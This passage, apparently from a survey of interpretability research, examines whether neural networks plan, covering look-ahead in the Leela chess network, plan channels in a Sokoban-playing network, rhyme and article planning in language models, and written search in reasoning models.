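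This can happen because look-ahead is only one of many influences on a move's score. Suppose look-ahead scores a sacrifice at 3 and a quiet move at 0. The network turns scores into probabilities by comparing their exponentials, so the sacrifice gets e³/(e³ + e⁰), or 95%. If a later layer subtracts 2 from the sacrifice for giving up material and adds 2 to the quiet move for keeping the king safe, the scores become 1 and 2. The sacrifice then falls to 27%, even though the look-ahead worked correctly.

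The forgotten puzzles fit this description. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had missed and miss 129 that it had solved.

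The steering result supports their explanation, but steering affects more than the override. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. So the change makes the network favor riskier moves in general, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices.

The late layers improve normal play. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the version without the last layer was rated 1670 and the full network 2268. Most sacrifices lose, so caution usually helps, but it fails in these positions. The training objective did not favor the mistakes. On the forgotten puzzles, the search used in Leela's training gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the right move. The network would probably have learned to play these moves if such positions had been common in its training games.

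Finding a look-ahead mechanism is therefore not enough to predict what a network will do, and a wrong move doesn't show that the mechanism is missing. An outside search can correct some of the network's wrong moves. With enough simulations, the full Leela engine finds the winning moves in forgotten puzzles.

### Planning-like behaviour in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible to solve.

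Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on this game by rewarding it for results. They gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square. At each step of the game, the network runs its three layers three times before it moves, and each run is called a tick. The memory carries over between ticks and between steps.

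Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. A system that plans should cope with new situations, learn from a modest number of examples and do better when it has more time to think. Their network solved 99% of new levels of the standard difficulty. It trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it wait for several steps before its first move. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory did not follow the layout of the board, gained nothing from waiting.

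A network that only reacted to familiar patterns would be unlikely to produce these results. But a set of heuristics that gradually improves an answer might also benefit from extra time, so later researchers looked for the plan itself inside the network.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that to count as planning, a network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The researchers trained a probe to read, for each square, whether the player will push a box off it and, if so, in which direction the next push will go. A second probe did the same for the player's own movements.

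The probes' readings, shown as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, although some arrows are missing or wrong. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows gradually matched its later moves more closely.

To test whether the network used this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then changed its activations so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and an arrow at the start of the long route pointed along it. When they did this in the third layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of a similar size produced these outcomes in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials.

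The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker. Bush and colleagues offered qualitative evidence, showing examples in which the arrows first followed an attractive but blocked route and then switched to a longer one that worked.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe could read at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Changing the arrow under a box sent the box in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. In 82.5% of cases, the change worked for at least one of the three alternative directions. It tended to fail when the new direction would have trapped the box.

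They also looked for signs of search but could not find a value attached to each plan. The levels that benefited most from waiting were not the ones where a standard search algorithm had to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains where the arrows come from. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. Many channels stand for a direction. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel has high values at the first two squares of the path, and a "right" channel has high values at the next two.

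The researchers identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan. When they cleared what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Some of the 59 channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold later moves. This lets the network plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down from the same square later.

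The plan grows in stages:

1. The network detects the boxes and targets and activates the squares next to them in the matching direction channels.
2. Small filters extend each path by a square at a time. Some work forwards from the boxes and others work backwards from the targets, until the two ends meet. The filters that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a path usually goes straight until something stops it.
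3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the channels. The same filters spread these values back along the path, which erases the last part of a dead end and lets another branch grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, their channels suppress each other, and the stronger one wins.

In one level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn. It went straight, later turned a corner and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall to the junction, and the path that turned there became active and met the path growing from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew its route through the wall.

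The filters encode how a push changes a box's position, so they amount to part of a world model that nobody supplied. The network applies the same filters at every tick, so it only has to learn them once. Activations fade as a path gets longer, which limits the procedure. The network failed on a 40 × 40 version of this level until the researchers multiplied the weights that update its memory by 1.2.

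### Why the network walks in circles

Because the plan grows a few squares at a time, the network needs several steps to complete a long plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player sometimes walks in a small circle at the start of a level without touching a box. Each step reduces the score by 0.1 points but gives the network three more ticks to improve its plan, so a circle of four steps loses 0.4 points and adds 12 ticks. Solving a level earns 10 points, so, ignoring the smaller rewards for individual boxes, the circle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than four percentage points.

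Several tests support this explanation. Most circles start within the first five steps, when a mistake is most likely to ruin the level. The plan is less accurate than usual when a circle begins, and it improves about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments without a circle. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The researchers also trained new versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these replaced much of the circling with standing still.

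The extra time keeps the network from pushing boxes too soon. In levels that it solved only after waiting, it would have put the first box on a target about four steps too early without the wait, which could block the way for the other boxes.

### Does the Sokoban network compare routes?

The 2024 study found no comparison of plans, but the later work on channels found something close to it. In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right or by going right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

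In another test, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7 squares long, each stopping two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter route still stopped two squares short, the network chose the shorter route. This resembles the test proposed earlier for the delivery robot. Both routes are present in the activations, the strength of each route works as a score, and changing which route is ahead reverses the choice.

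All three claims hold for the Sokoban network, though the third only in a limited form. The network represents future moves, uses them, and compares competing pieces of a route. No one has shown that it scores complete plans by their predicted results, which is what the 2024 study looked for. The two findings are compatible because the network can resolve a conflict at one square without computing the total value of either plan.

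The network's score also differs from the training reward, which took away points for every step. A planner that used that reward would prefer the 7-square route in both tests. The network normally takes short routes only because they connect to the target sooner. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the channel strengths "sort of a value function" in their slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, and describe the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer label fits if route strength counts as an objective, but someone who predicted the network's choices from its training reward would have got the first of these tests wrong.

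Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and filters. But the researchers can't yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the player's starting position by a single square sometimes changes the plan.

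## Do language models plan words before they write them?

A language model outputs one token at a time, and its basic training rewards it only for predicting the next one. Yet it can write a second line of verse that rhymes with the first and makes sense throughout. It might improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, but by then there may be no rhyming word that fits what it has already written. Or it might choose the final word first and write towards it. That would be a small case of latent planning, because the chosen word would exist only in the activations until the model writes it at the end of the line.

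Experiments show that some models choose a word in advance and prepare for it. But in most of the models whose internals researchers have examined, the preparation covers only a few words, and many rhymes need less planning than they seem to.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

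Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model that approximates Haiku's computation with 30 million "features". Each feature is active on few inputs and often stands for one recognisable concept, such as rabbits. They used this model to trace which features led to the word "rabbit", then checked the result by changing those features in Haiku itself.

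The trace led back to the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, Haiku wrote lines that led to "habit" instead. When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", Haiku became likely to end the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme. This worked only when they made the change at the line break.

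The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated other features that are typically active before phrases like "like a", which led Haiku to write a comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. A line about moonlight that had ended with "night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Other lines made less sense, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

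Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some of these features or Haiku doesn't always plan. They also say their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are cases where it succeeded. The study therefore shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

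### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, sets two conditions for planning. Forward planning means the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to write that word later. Backward planning means the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

A model can meet the first condition without the second. When it reads "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called. The representation of "Austin" did not influence the words leading up to it, so this is forward planning only.

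Hanna and Ameisen's main test uses unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant" and "a" if it is going to write "bookkeeper", so the right article depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. They looked inside five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In the largest, the description activates features for "accountant", these activate further features that favour "an", and the model writes "an" and then "accountant".

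Of the 458 nouns in the test, 353 take "a", so a model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time. The nouns that take "an" are therefore the informative cases. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, chose "a" every time. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better on the "an" cases, but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

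The small models failed even though they had the knowledge they needed. In another test, a model had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where "is" is correct because the coming number is 1. Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they did the subtraction correctly but didn't use the result early enough to choose the verb.

To test whether the planning features mattered, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in examples that a model had answered correctly, and the model became less likely to choose "an". In examples that a model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Amplifying random features didn't have this effect. Neither change had much effect on sentences that take "a", probably because "a" is the default and the model needs a plan mainly to choose "an".

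The "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate features that select an article, rather than directly because the two words often go together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the feature while freezing all the others, so that it could act only directly, and the effect was much weaker. The same kind of mechanism appears with "is 1", which a model is less likely to treat as one long word than "an accountant". This makes it less likely that the model chooses "an" only because it has begun writing "an accountant" as a single word.

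This is planning by the report's definition, but on a very small scale, because the planned word comes right after the word it affects. The ability also doesn't carry over to every similar task. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", no Qwen-3 model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right. The researchers found few planning features there, and changing them had little effect. They think models learn a separate planning mechanism for each task where planning reduces training errors enough.

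### Rhyming with little preparation

Couplets need a longer plan, but the Qwen-3 models mostly wrote them without one. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Tracing the larger models' computation showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending caused the model to attend to the end of the first line, retrieve its sound and output a word that matched.

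They then changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line to ones for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the features influenced a word several tokens later, which is forward planning.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took second lines that a model had written with and without steering towards a new rhyme, and removed the last word of each. They then had the model supply a last word while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme, the lines written under steering should have made the rhyme easier to reach, but they made almost no difference. In a minority of couplets, the larger models did seem to plan a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" could be active just before the model wrote "in the night". But Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is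 rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues gave the first line of Haiku's carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters. Gemma continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To pass their test for planning, a feature had to represent a later word, and suppressing it early had to change the next word, alter the words in between and remove the later word. No feature passed. The features that favoured "habit" affected the output only when Gemma was about to write that word. Gemma had improvised the rhyme, so a rhyme alone isn't evidence of a plan.

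In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations separately over lines ending in one rhyme, such as "sick", and lines ending in another, such as "pain". Adding the difference to the activations at the last word of a new first line steered the model from one rhyme to the other. In most models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

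Maar and colleagues also tested whether models write the second line to lead up to its final word. They removed the first line and the final word, leaving something like "And stood for years, enduring every", and asked the model to finish it. The models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even though the first line was gone. When the test was repeated with lines written under steering, the models supplied the new rhyme at a similar rate. The researchers also steered the answers to questions, and all 23 models changed their use of "a" and "an" to suit the new answer. They conclude that planning is present in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

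The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues count any preparation above chance as planning, and they switch the steering off before they test the line. Hanna and Ameisen leave it on, so it can supply the new rhyme after either line, which may hide a modest amount of preparation. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward from the end of the first line. These heads mostly affect the output towards the end of the second line. The model may therefore adjust only its last few words to suit the rhyme, rather than compose the whole line around it.

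### Information that a model holds but does not use

Several studies look for plans by training probes to predict future words from a model's activations. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model plans. If a model only outputs the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict the 6 from the model's activations at 2, because 6 always comes two steps later, whether or not the model planned it.

Hanna and Ameisen found a likely case in ordinary text of activations that predict a later word without being used to plan for it. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals would appear. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The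 model wrote that other animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The information might also be stored at earlier tokens, which the replacement didn't change. But the wording before the animal also showed little sign of planning. One sentence described "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives fit many other animals.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui compared probes and interventions on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Their probes could often detect the coming rhyme in the models' activations at the line break, and the signal grew stronger with model size. But in ordinary prose, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

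To test whether the models use it, Ma and Rui applied activation patching, the method researchers had used on Leela. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright", replaced its activations at one token with those from a run on the same line ending in "fear", and checked whether the couplet now rhymed with "fear". The table gives the average result for five such pairs, with the replacement made in every layer.

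| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word | New rhyme after replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which the line break had a substantial effect. Its early layers rely on the last word of the first line, but at around layer 30 information about the rhyme moves to the line break, and the model uses it from there when processing later tokens. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. The other models continued to rely on the last word of the first line, even when a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is much larger than Gemma.

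This result also affects how to interpret steering at the last word, where Maar and colleagues' method worked in every model. Replacing "fright" with "fear" there changes what the model has to rhyme with. If the model looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme, the replacement will change the ending even though the model didn't choose one in advance. Haiku's features at the line break are better evidence that the model had chosen an ending, because they stood for particular words, "rabbit" and "habit", and not only for a sound.

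There is partial evidence that Gemma-3-27B plans words before writing them. The model carries the rhyme to a new position and uses it from there, but Ma and Rui measured only whether the rhyme changed, not whether the model had settled on a particular word.

### How far ahead the plans reach

Computer code gives some of the clearest cases of a plan that reaches past the next few words. Nainani and colleagues examined programming problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. One asked for a list of pairs sorted by the second item of each. After a comma, the solution gives the sorting function an extra instruction ending in "x[1]", where 1 means the second item because programs count from 0. A feature for the "1" was already active eight tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the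 comma, so the program sorted the list incorrectly.

In another problem, suppressing a feature for an upcoming "2" made the model abandon a formula and start a recursive calculation, which failed. This case is harder to interpret because any disturbance large enough to switch the program to another method would also remove the "2", which the new method doesn't contain. The test partly guards against this by considering only features that represent the later token and excluding outputs that turn into nonsense.

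Gemma switched between planning and improvising on similar problems, and even from one token to the next. The base model, without instruction tuning, solved the problems where the tuned model improvised but did worse on those where the tuned model planned. The base model still made some plans, so Nainani and colleagues think instruction tuning improves an ability it already has.

A plan may also change as the model writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, suggest that human-written prompts are slightly unfamiliar to a model because its own text differs from human text. The model therefore starts with more uncertainty about what the prompt calls for and relies on general expectations. As its own output fills the context, that uncertainty falls and the model settles on a plan. If so, early activations would predict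 later words poorly because the plan has changed by then.

In one test, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for 60 random guesses of people's heights. A regression, which works much like a probe, predicted later guesses from the models' activations. Its accuracy fell quickly as it predicted further ahead. But predictions eight tokens ahead, or about three guesses, improved as the list grew. By the end of the list, they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

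In a second test, the models continued lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged about −2, and its later numbers moved towards 10. When it continued a list it had written itself, its first number averaged 9.4.

These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the models were planning. Yan and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, and a list written that way can fall into a repeating pattern. Its later numbers would then be predictable because they continue the pattern, as in 0, 2, 4, 6. The correction in the second test could come from the model rereading its own list at each step. Changing the model's activations could separate these explanations from planning, but Yan and colleagues didn't do that.

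The evidence for planning is weaker still over longer stretches of text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories, and labelled the main events by whether they changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes predicted these types at least four events ahead with better than baseline accuracy, but they clearly outperformed predictors given only the text so far when predicting the next event and not later ones. Much of what the probes found further ahead may therefore be what a reader could guess from the plot.

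Jung and colleagues also steered one of the models, OLMo, towards or away from events that change relationships. Strong steering changed the share of such events but made the stories somewhat worse, and the same method didn't work on Gemma. Because they steered at every token, even the OLMo result doesn't show that the model had planned an event before writing it.

A model's final answer can also be hard to predict from its activations until it has nearly finished its reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict the answer from the model's activations at each point in a written chain of thought. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier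 questions, early activations roughly indicated the answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching rather than a detailed plan of the reasoning.

### Candidates without a known comparison

At the line break, Haiku had active features for at least two endings to the next line, "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features led it to end the line with "habit" instead. This is the most direct evidence that a language model holds several possible endings at once.

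Small models trained to find paths through networks of points also seem to keep track of more than one route. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave each problem two correct routes and one decoy, with no intermediate points in common. They compressed the model's activations into short codes and measured how much information the codes carried about each route before the model wrote its answer. On short routes, the codes from a model with standard training carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct route the model didn't choose as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio was 1.45.

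The model evidently distinguishes a usable route from a useless one, but it may not compare the two usable routes. It might mark every point that connects to the goal, then follow whichever marked point comes first. The researchers also measured only a statistical relationship and didn't test whether changing the information about the other route would change the model's choice.

None of these studies identifies an evaluation function for the candidates. The strength of the "rabbit" and "habit" features might serve as a score, much as the strength of competing routes does in the Sokoban network. But every language model assigns probabilities to many possible next words and outputs one of them. A model could choose between two rhymes the same way, selecting the more familiar or more closely related word before working out what line would lead to it.

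To separate these possibilities, researchers could choose first lines after which "rabbit" is initially the stronger candidate but every line that leads to it would be awkward. If the model worked out those lines and scored them, "habit" should overtake "rabbit" before the second line begins, and changing the model's representation of the awkward line should put "rabbit" back ahead. Without such a result, the evidence supports look-ahead in some language models but not search. Researchers haven't found such scores even in chess-playing models, where they have found that disturbing one line of play affects another.

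All of these models are smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026. The largest that Ma and Rui tested has 70 billion parameters, and the detailed work on Qwen-3 only covers models up to 14 billion. Researchers have since swapped a planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that experiment is mainly about whether people can read such plans.

Newer models may well plan further ahead. Planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, and Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary training does little to encourage it. In ordinary training, the model predicts each word of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still has "an", so the mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model often continues from its own output, so a badly chosen word makes everything after it harder to get right. Developers now use much more reinforcement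 learning, especially for models that reason in writing before they answer.

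## Do reasoning models compare alternatives in their written reasoning?

Reasoning models are language models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. In it, they often try an approach, find that it fails and go back to try another. This written search can run for thousands of tokens and is much easier to study than a search in activations. The models do compare alternatives in their writing, but often repetitively and with little deep look-ahead. Programs built around the models also compare alternatives.

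### How training lengthens the reasoning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers often use this method. The Chinese company DeepSeek documented an early case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but no reward for reasoning in a particular way.

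For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and each attempt received the score

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 attempts and s is their standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and, leaving the format aside, each of those earns 1. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so the right attempts score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training raises the probability of the first group and lowers that of the second. If the right attempts check their results more often than the wrong ones do, checking becomes more common, although nobody asked for it. If all 16 fail, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

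R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew steadily longer, and it increasingly reviewed its own steps and explored other solutions.

### A search written as text

Researchers often study this behaviour with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a model's reasoning might run like this:

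| Text | Part of the search |
|---|---|
| Try 30 + 4 = 34. That leaves 25 and 3. | First candidate |
| 34 − 25 + 3 = 12, too low. 34 + 25 − 3 = 56, too high. | Evaluation |
| Go back to the original four numbers. | Backtracking |
| 32 is 8 × 4, so make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | Subgoal, found by working back from the target |
| 25 + 3 − 30 = −2. No. | Second candidate and its evaluation |
| 30 − 25 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32. | Third candidate, which passes |

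There are six ways to pick the first two numbers and four operations to join them, which makes 24 possible first steps. The next step has 12 options and the last has 4, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences, not counting the two possible orders for subtraction and division. The subgoal immediately rules out most of them. *ReJump* (2025) similarly turns real reasoning texts into trees, labelling each move as a calculation, a check or a return to an earlier point.

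Candidates are easy to evaluate in Countdown because each one either reaches the target or doesn't, so the model can stop at the first one that does. In a board game, the model has to give each candidate move some kind of score and compare the scores.

### From outside programs to written search

In early attempts, a separate program managed the search. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the Game of 24, a version of Countdown in which the target is always 24. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the program prompted GPT-4 to propose first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then had GPT-4 judge three times whether each set of remaining numbers could reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the five highest-rated candidates and repeated the procedure for the next step.

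GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games this way, compared with 4% when it wrote one ordinary chain of thought. When it wrote 100 separate chains for each game, at least one was correct in only 49% of the games, so extra attempts alone would not have closed the gap. About 60% of the ordinary chains had already failed after the first step, and the model could not recover from that without going back.

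Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model to manage the search itself. They used twelve simple search programs to produce 500,000 written searches through Countdown problems, including dead ends. Only 57% of the searches reached the target. They trained a model of 250 million parameters from scratch on all 500,000, and a second model on only the best solution to each of the same problems. The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems, and the one trained on best solutions solved 25.73%, so training on mistakes and recoveries worked better than training on only right answers.

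The model also had to supply the world model by doing its own arithmetic and keeping track of which numbers remained. After further training that rewarded correct solutions, it solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the twelve programs could solve.

### Why some models learn to search and others don't

R1-Zero had no such examples to imitate. But reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that already appears in some successful attempts, so the result should depend on a model's habits before that training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, using two 3-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They looked for four habits, all of which appear in the example above: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards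 from the target.

Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores on Countdown. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown all four habits more often from the start, and it checked and backtracked more as its scores improved.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on sample solutions that displayed them. Llama then improved as much as Qwen had. Samples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked equally well. Samples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at roughly 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help. Llama also caught up after training on mathematical documents that the researchers had selected for these habits and rewritten, so the examples did not have to come from Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues still tested Llama on Countdown,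 though, and they expect other tasks to favour other habits.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million reasoning texts from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models changed strategy partway through in about 6.31% of the texts, and the change seldom improved accuracy. However, nearly a third of the texts came from a model attempting sliding-block puzzles that it almost never solved, where no change of strategy was likely to help. Prompting the models to reconsider when they were uncertain raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 8.41 percentage points.

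*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, another small model, revised its reasoning more before wrong answers than before right ones, with bursts of backtracking late in the text. Hard problems could cause both the revisions and the errors, so this doesn't show that backtracking is harmful.

### Wandering through the options

A search program keeps a list of what it has tried, but a reasoning model has only its own text as a record and may not use it well. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models do not explore possible solutions systematically. They call exploration systematic if it reaches a solution and every step is legal and helps either to find a solution or to rule something out.

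One example is the Game of 24 with 12, 13, 2 and 8. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Alibaba's QwQ-32B returned to the same two ideas about 90 times and used up its token budget without answering. Other models skipped branches, went back to the wrong point or relied on information that an earlier step had made out of date.

Lu and colleagues also explain why such faults can stay hidden on easy problems. Suppose a problem takes d yes-or-no decisions and has m solutions, and the model keeps the branch it needs with probability q at each decision. They give its chance of finding a solution as

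1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.9 and m = 10, the chance of success is above 99.9% for problems with 5 decisions, 77% for 20 and 15% for 40. Testing the model only on short problems would therefore make it seem nearly perfect.

They checked the pattern on a task that requires listing every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them repeated. All six models they tested, including OpenAI's o3, covered a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew. Unlike this task, most practical searches succeed by ignoring nearly all of the options. The models also had to write their reasoning in a prescribed format, which may have hurt their performance.

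Newer models plan well despite such faults. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, while the strongest conventional planning program, which searches explicitly, solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. Gemini did worse when meaningless symbols replaced the names in the tasks, so its success probably depended partly on familiar patterns.

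### Broad comparison, shallow look-ahead

The best test of whether models compare the options they write about is a study that used a simple board game. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. Full reasoning was available for 14 of the models, and another model turned 9,696 reasoning texts from them into trees of the moves the player had considered.

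The models' average depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move. Earlier research estimated that human players look 4 to 6 moves ahead, but it inferred this from their choices rather than from written reasoning. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Depth had no detectable effect on winning once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves considered.

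They then compared two rules for predicting which move a model would choose. The first scores the position immediately after each candidate move. The second applies minimax to the whole written tree, so that later positions determine the score. The first rule predicted better for every model. When the rules disagreed and one of them was right, the first was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. In those 1,236 cases, the model chose the move with the higher immediate score even though minimax on its own written tree favored another.

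Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of the reasoning and had three of the models choose again. Removing the discussion of the chosen move, along with the concluding paragraphs, changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model. Removing the longest discussion of a rejected move changed the choice in at most 1.2% of turns. When they restored only the paragraphs about the chosen move's immediate consequences, the choice changed in less than 5% of turns, and also restoring the deeper analysis made little difference.

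So these models search by generating several candidates, assessing them and using the assessments to choose, but they mostly look only one move ahead. The deletions may understate the value of looking further, because a restored paragraph can contain a conclusion the model reached using the deeper analysis.

Go problems show how much a model's success depends on thinking of the right candidate move. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models positions in which one move saves or captures a group of stones. The table shows how often each system found that move without a list of options. KataGo is a Go program that combines tree search with a neural network, as AlphaZero does. The unguided search has no network to suggest moves.

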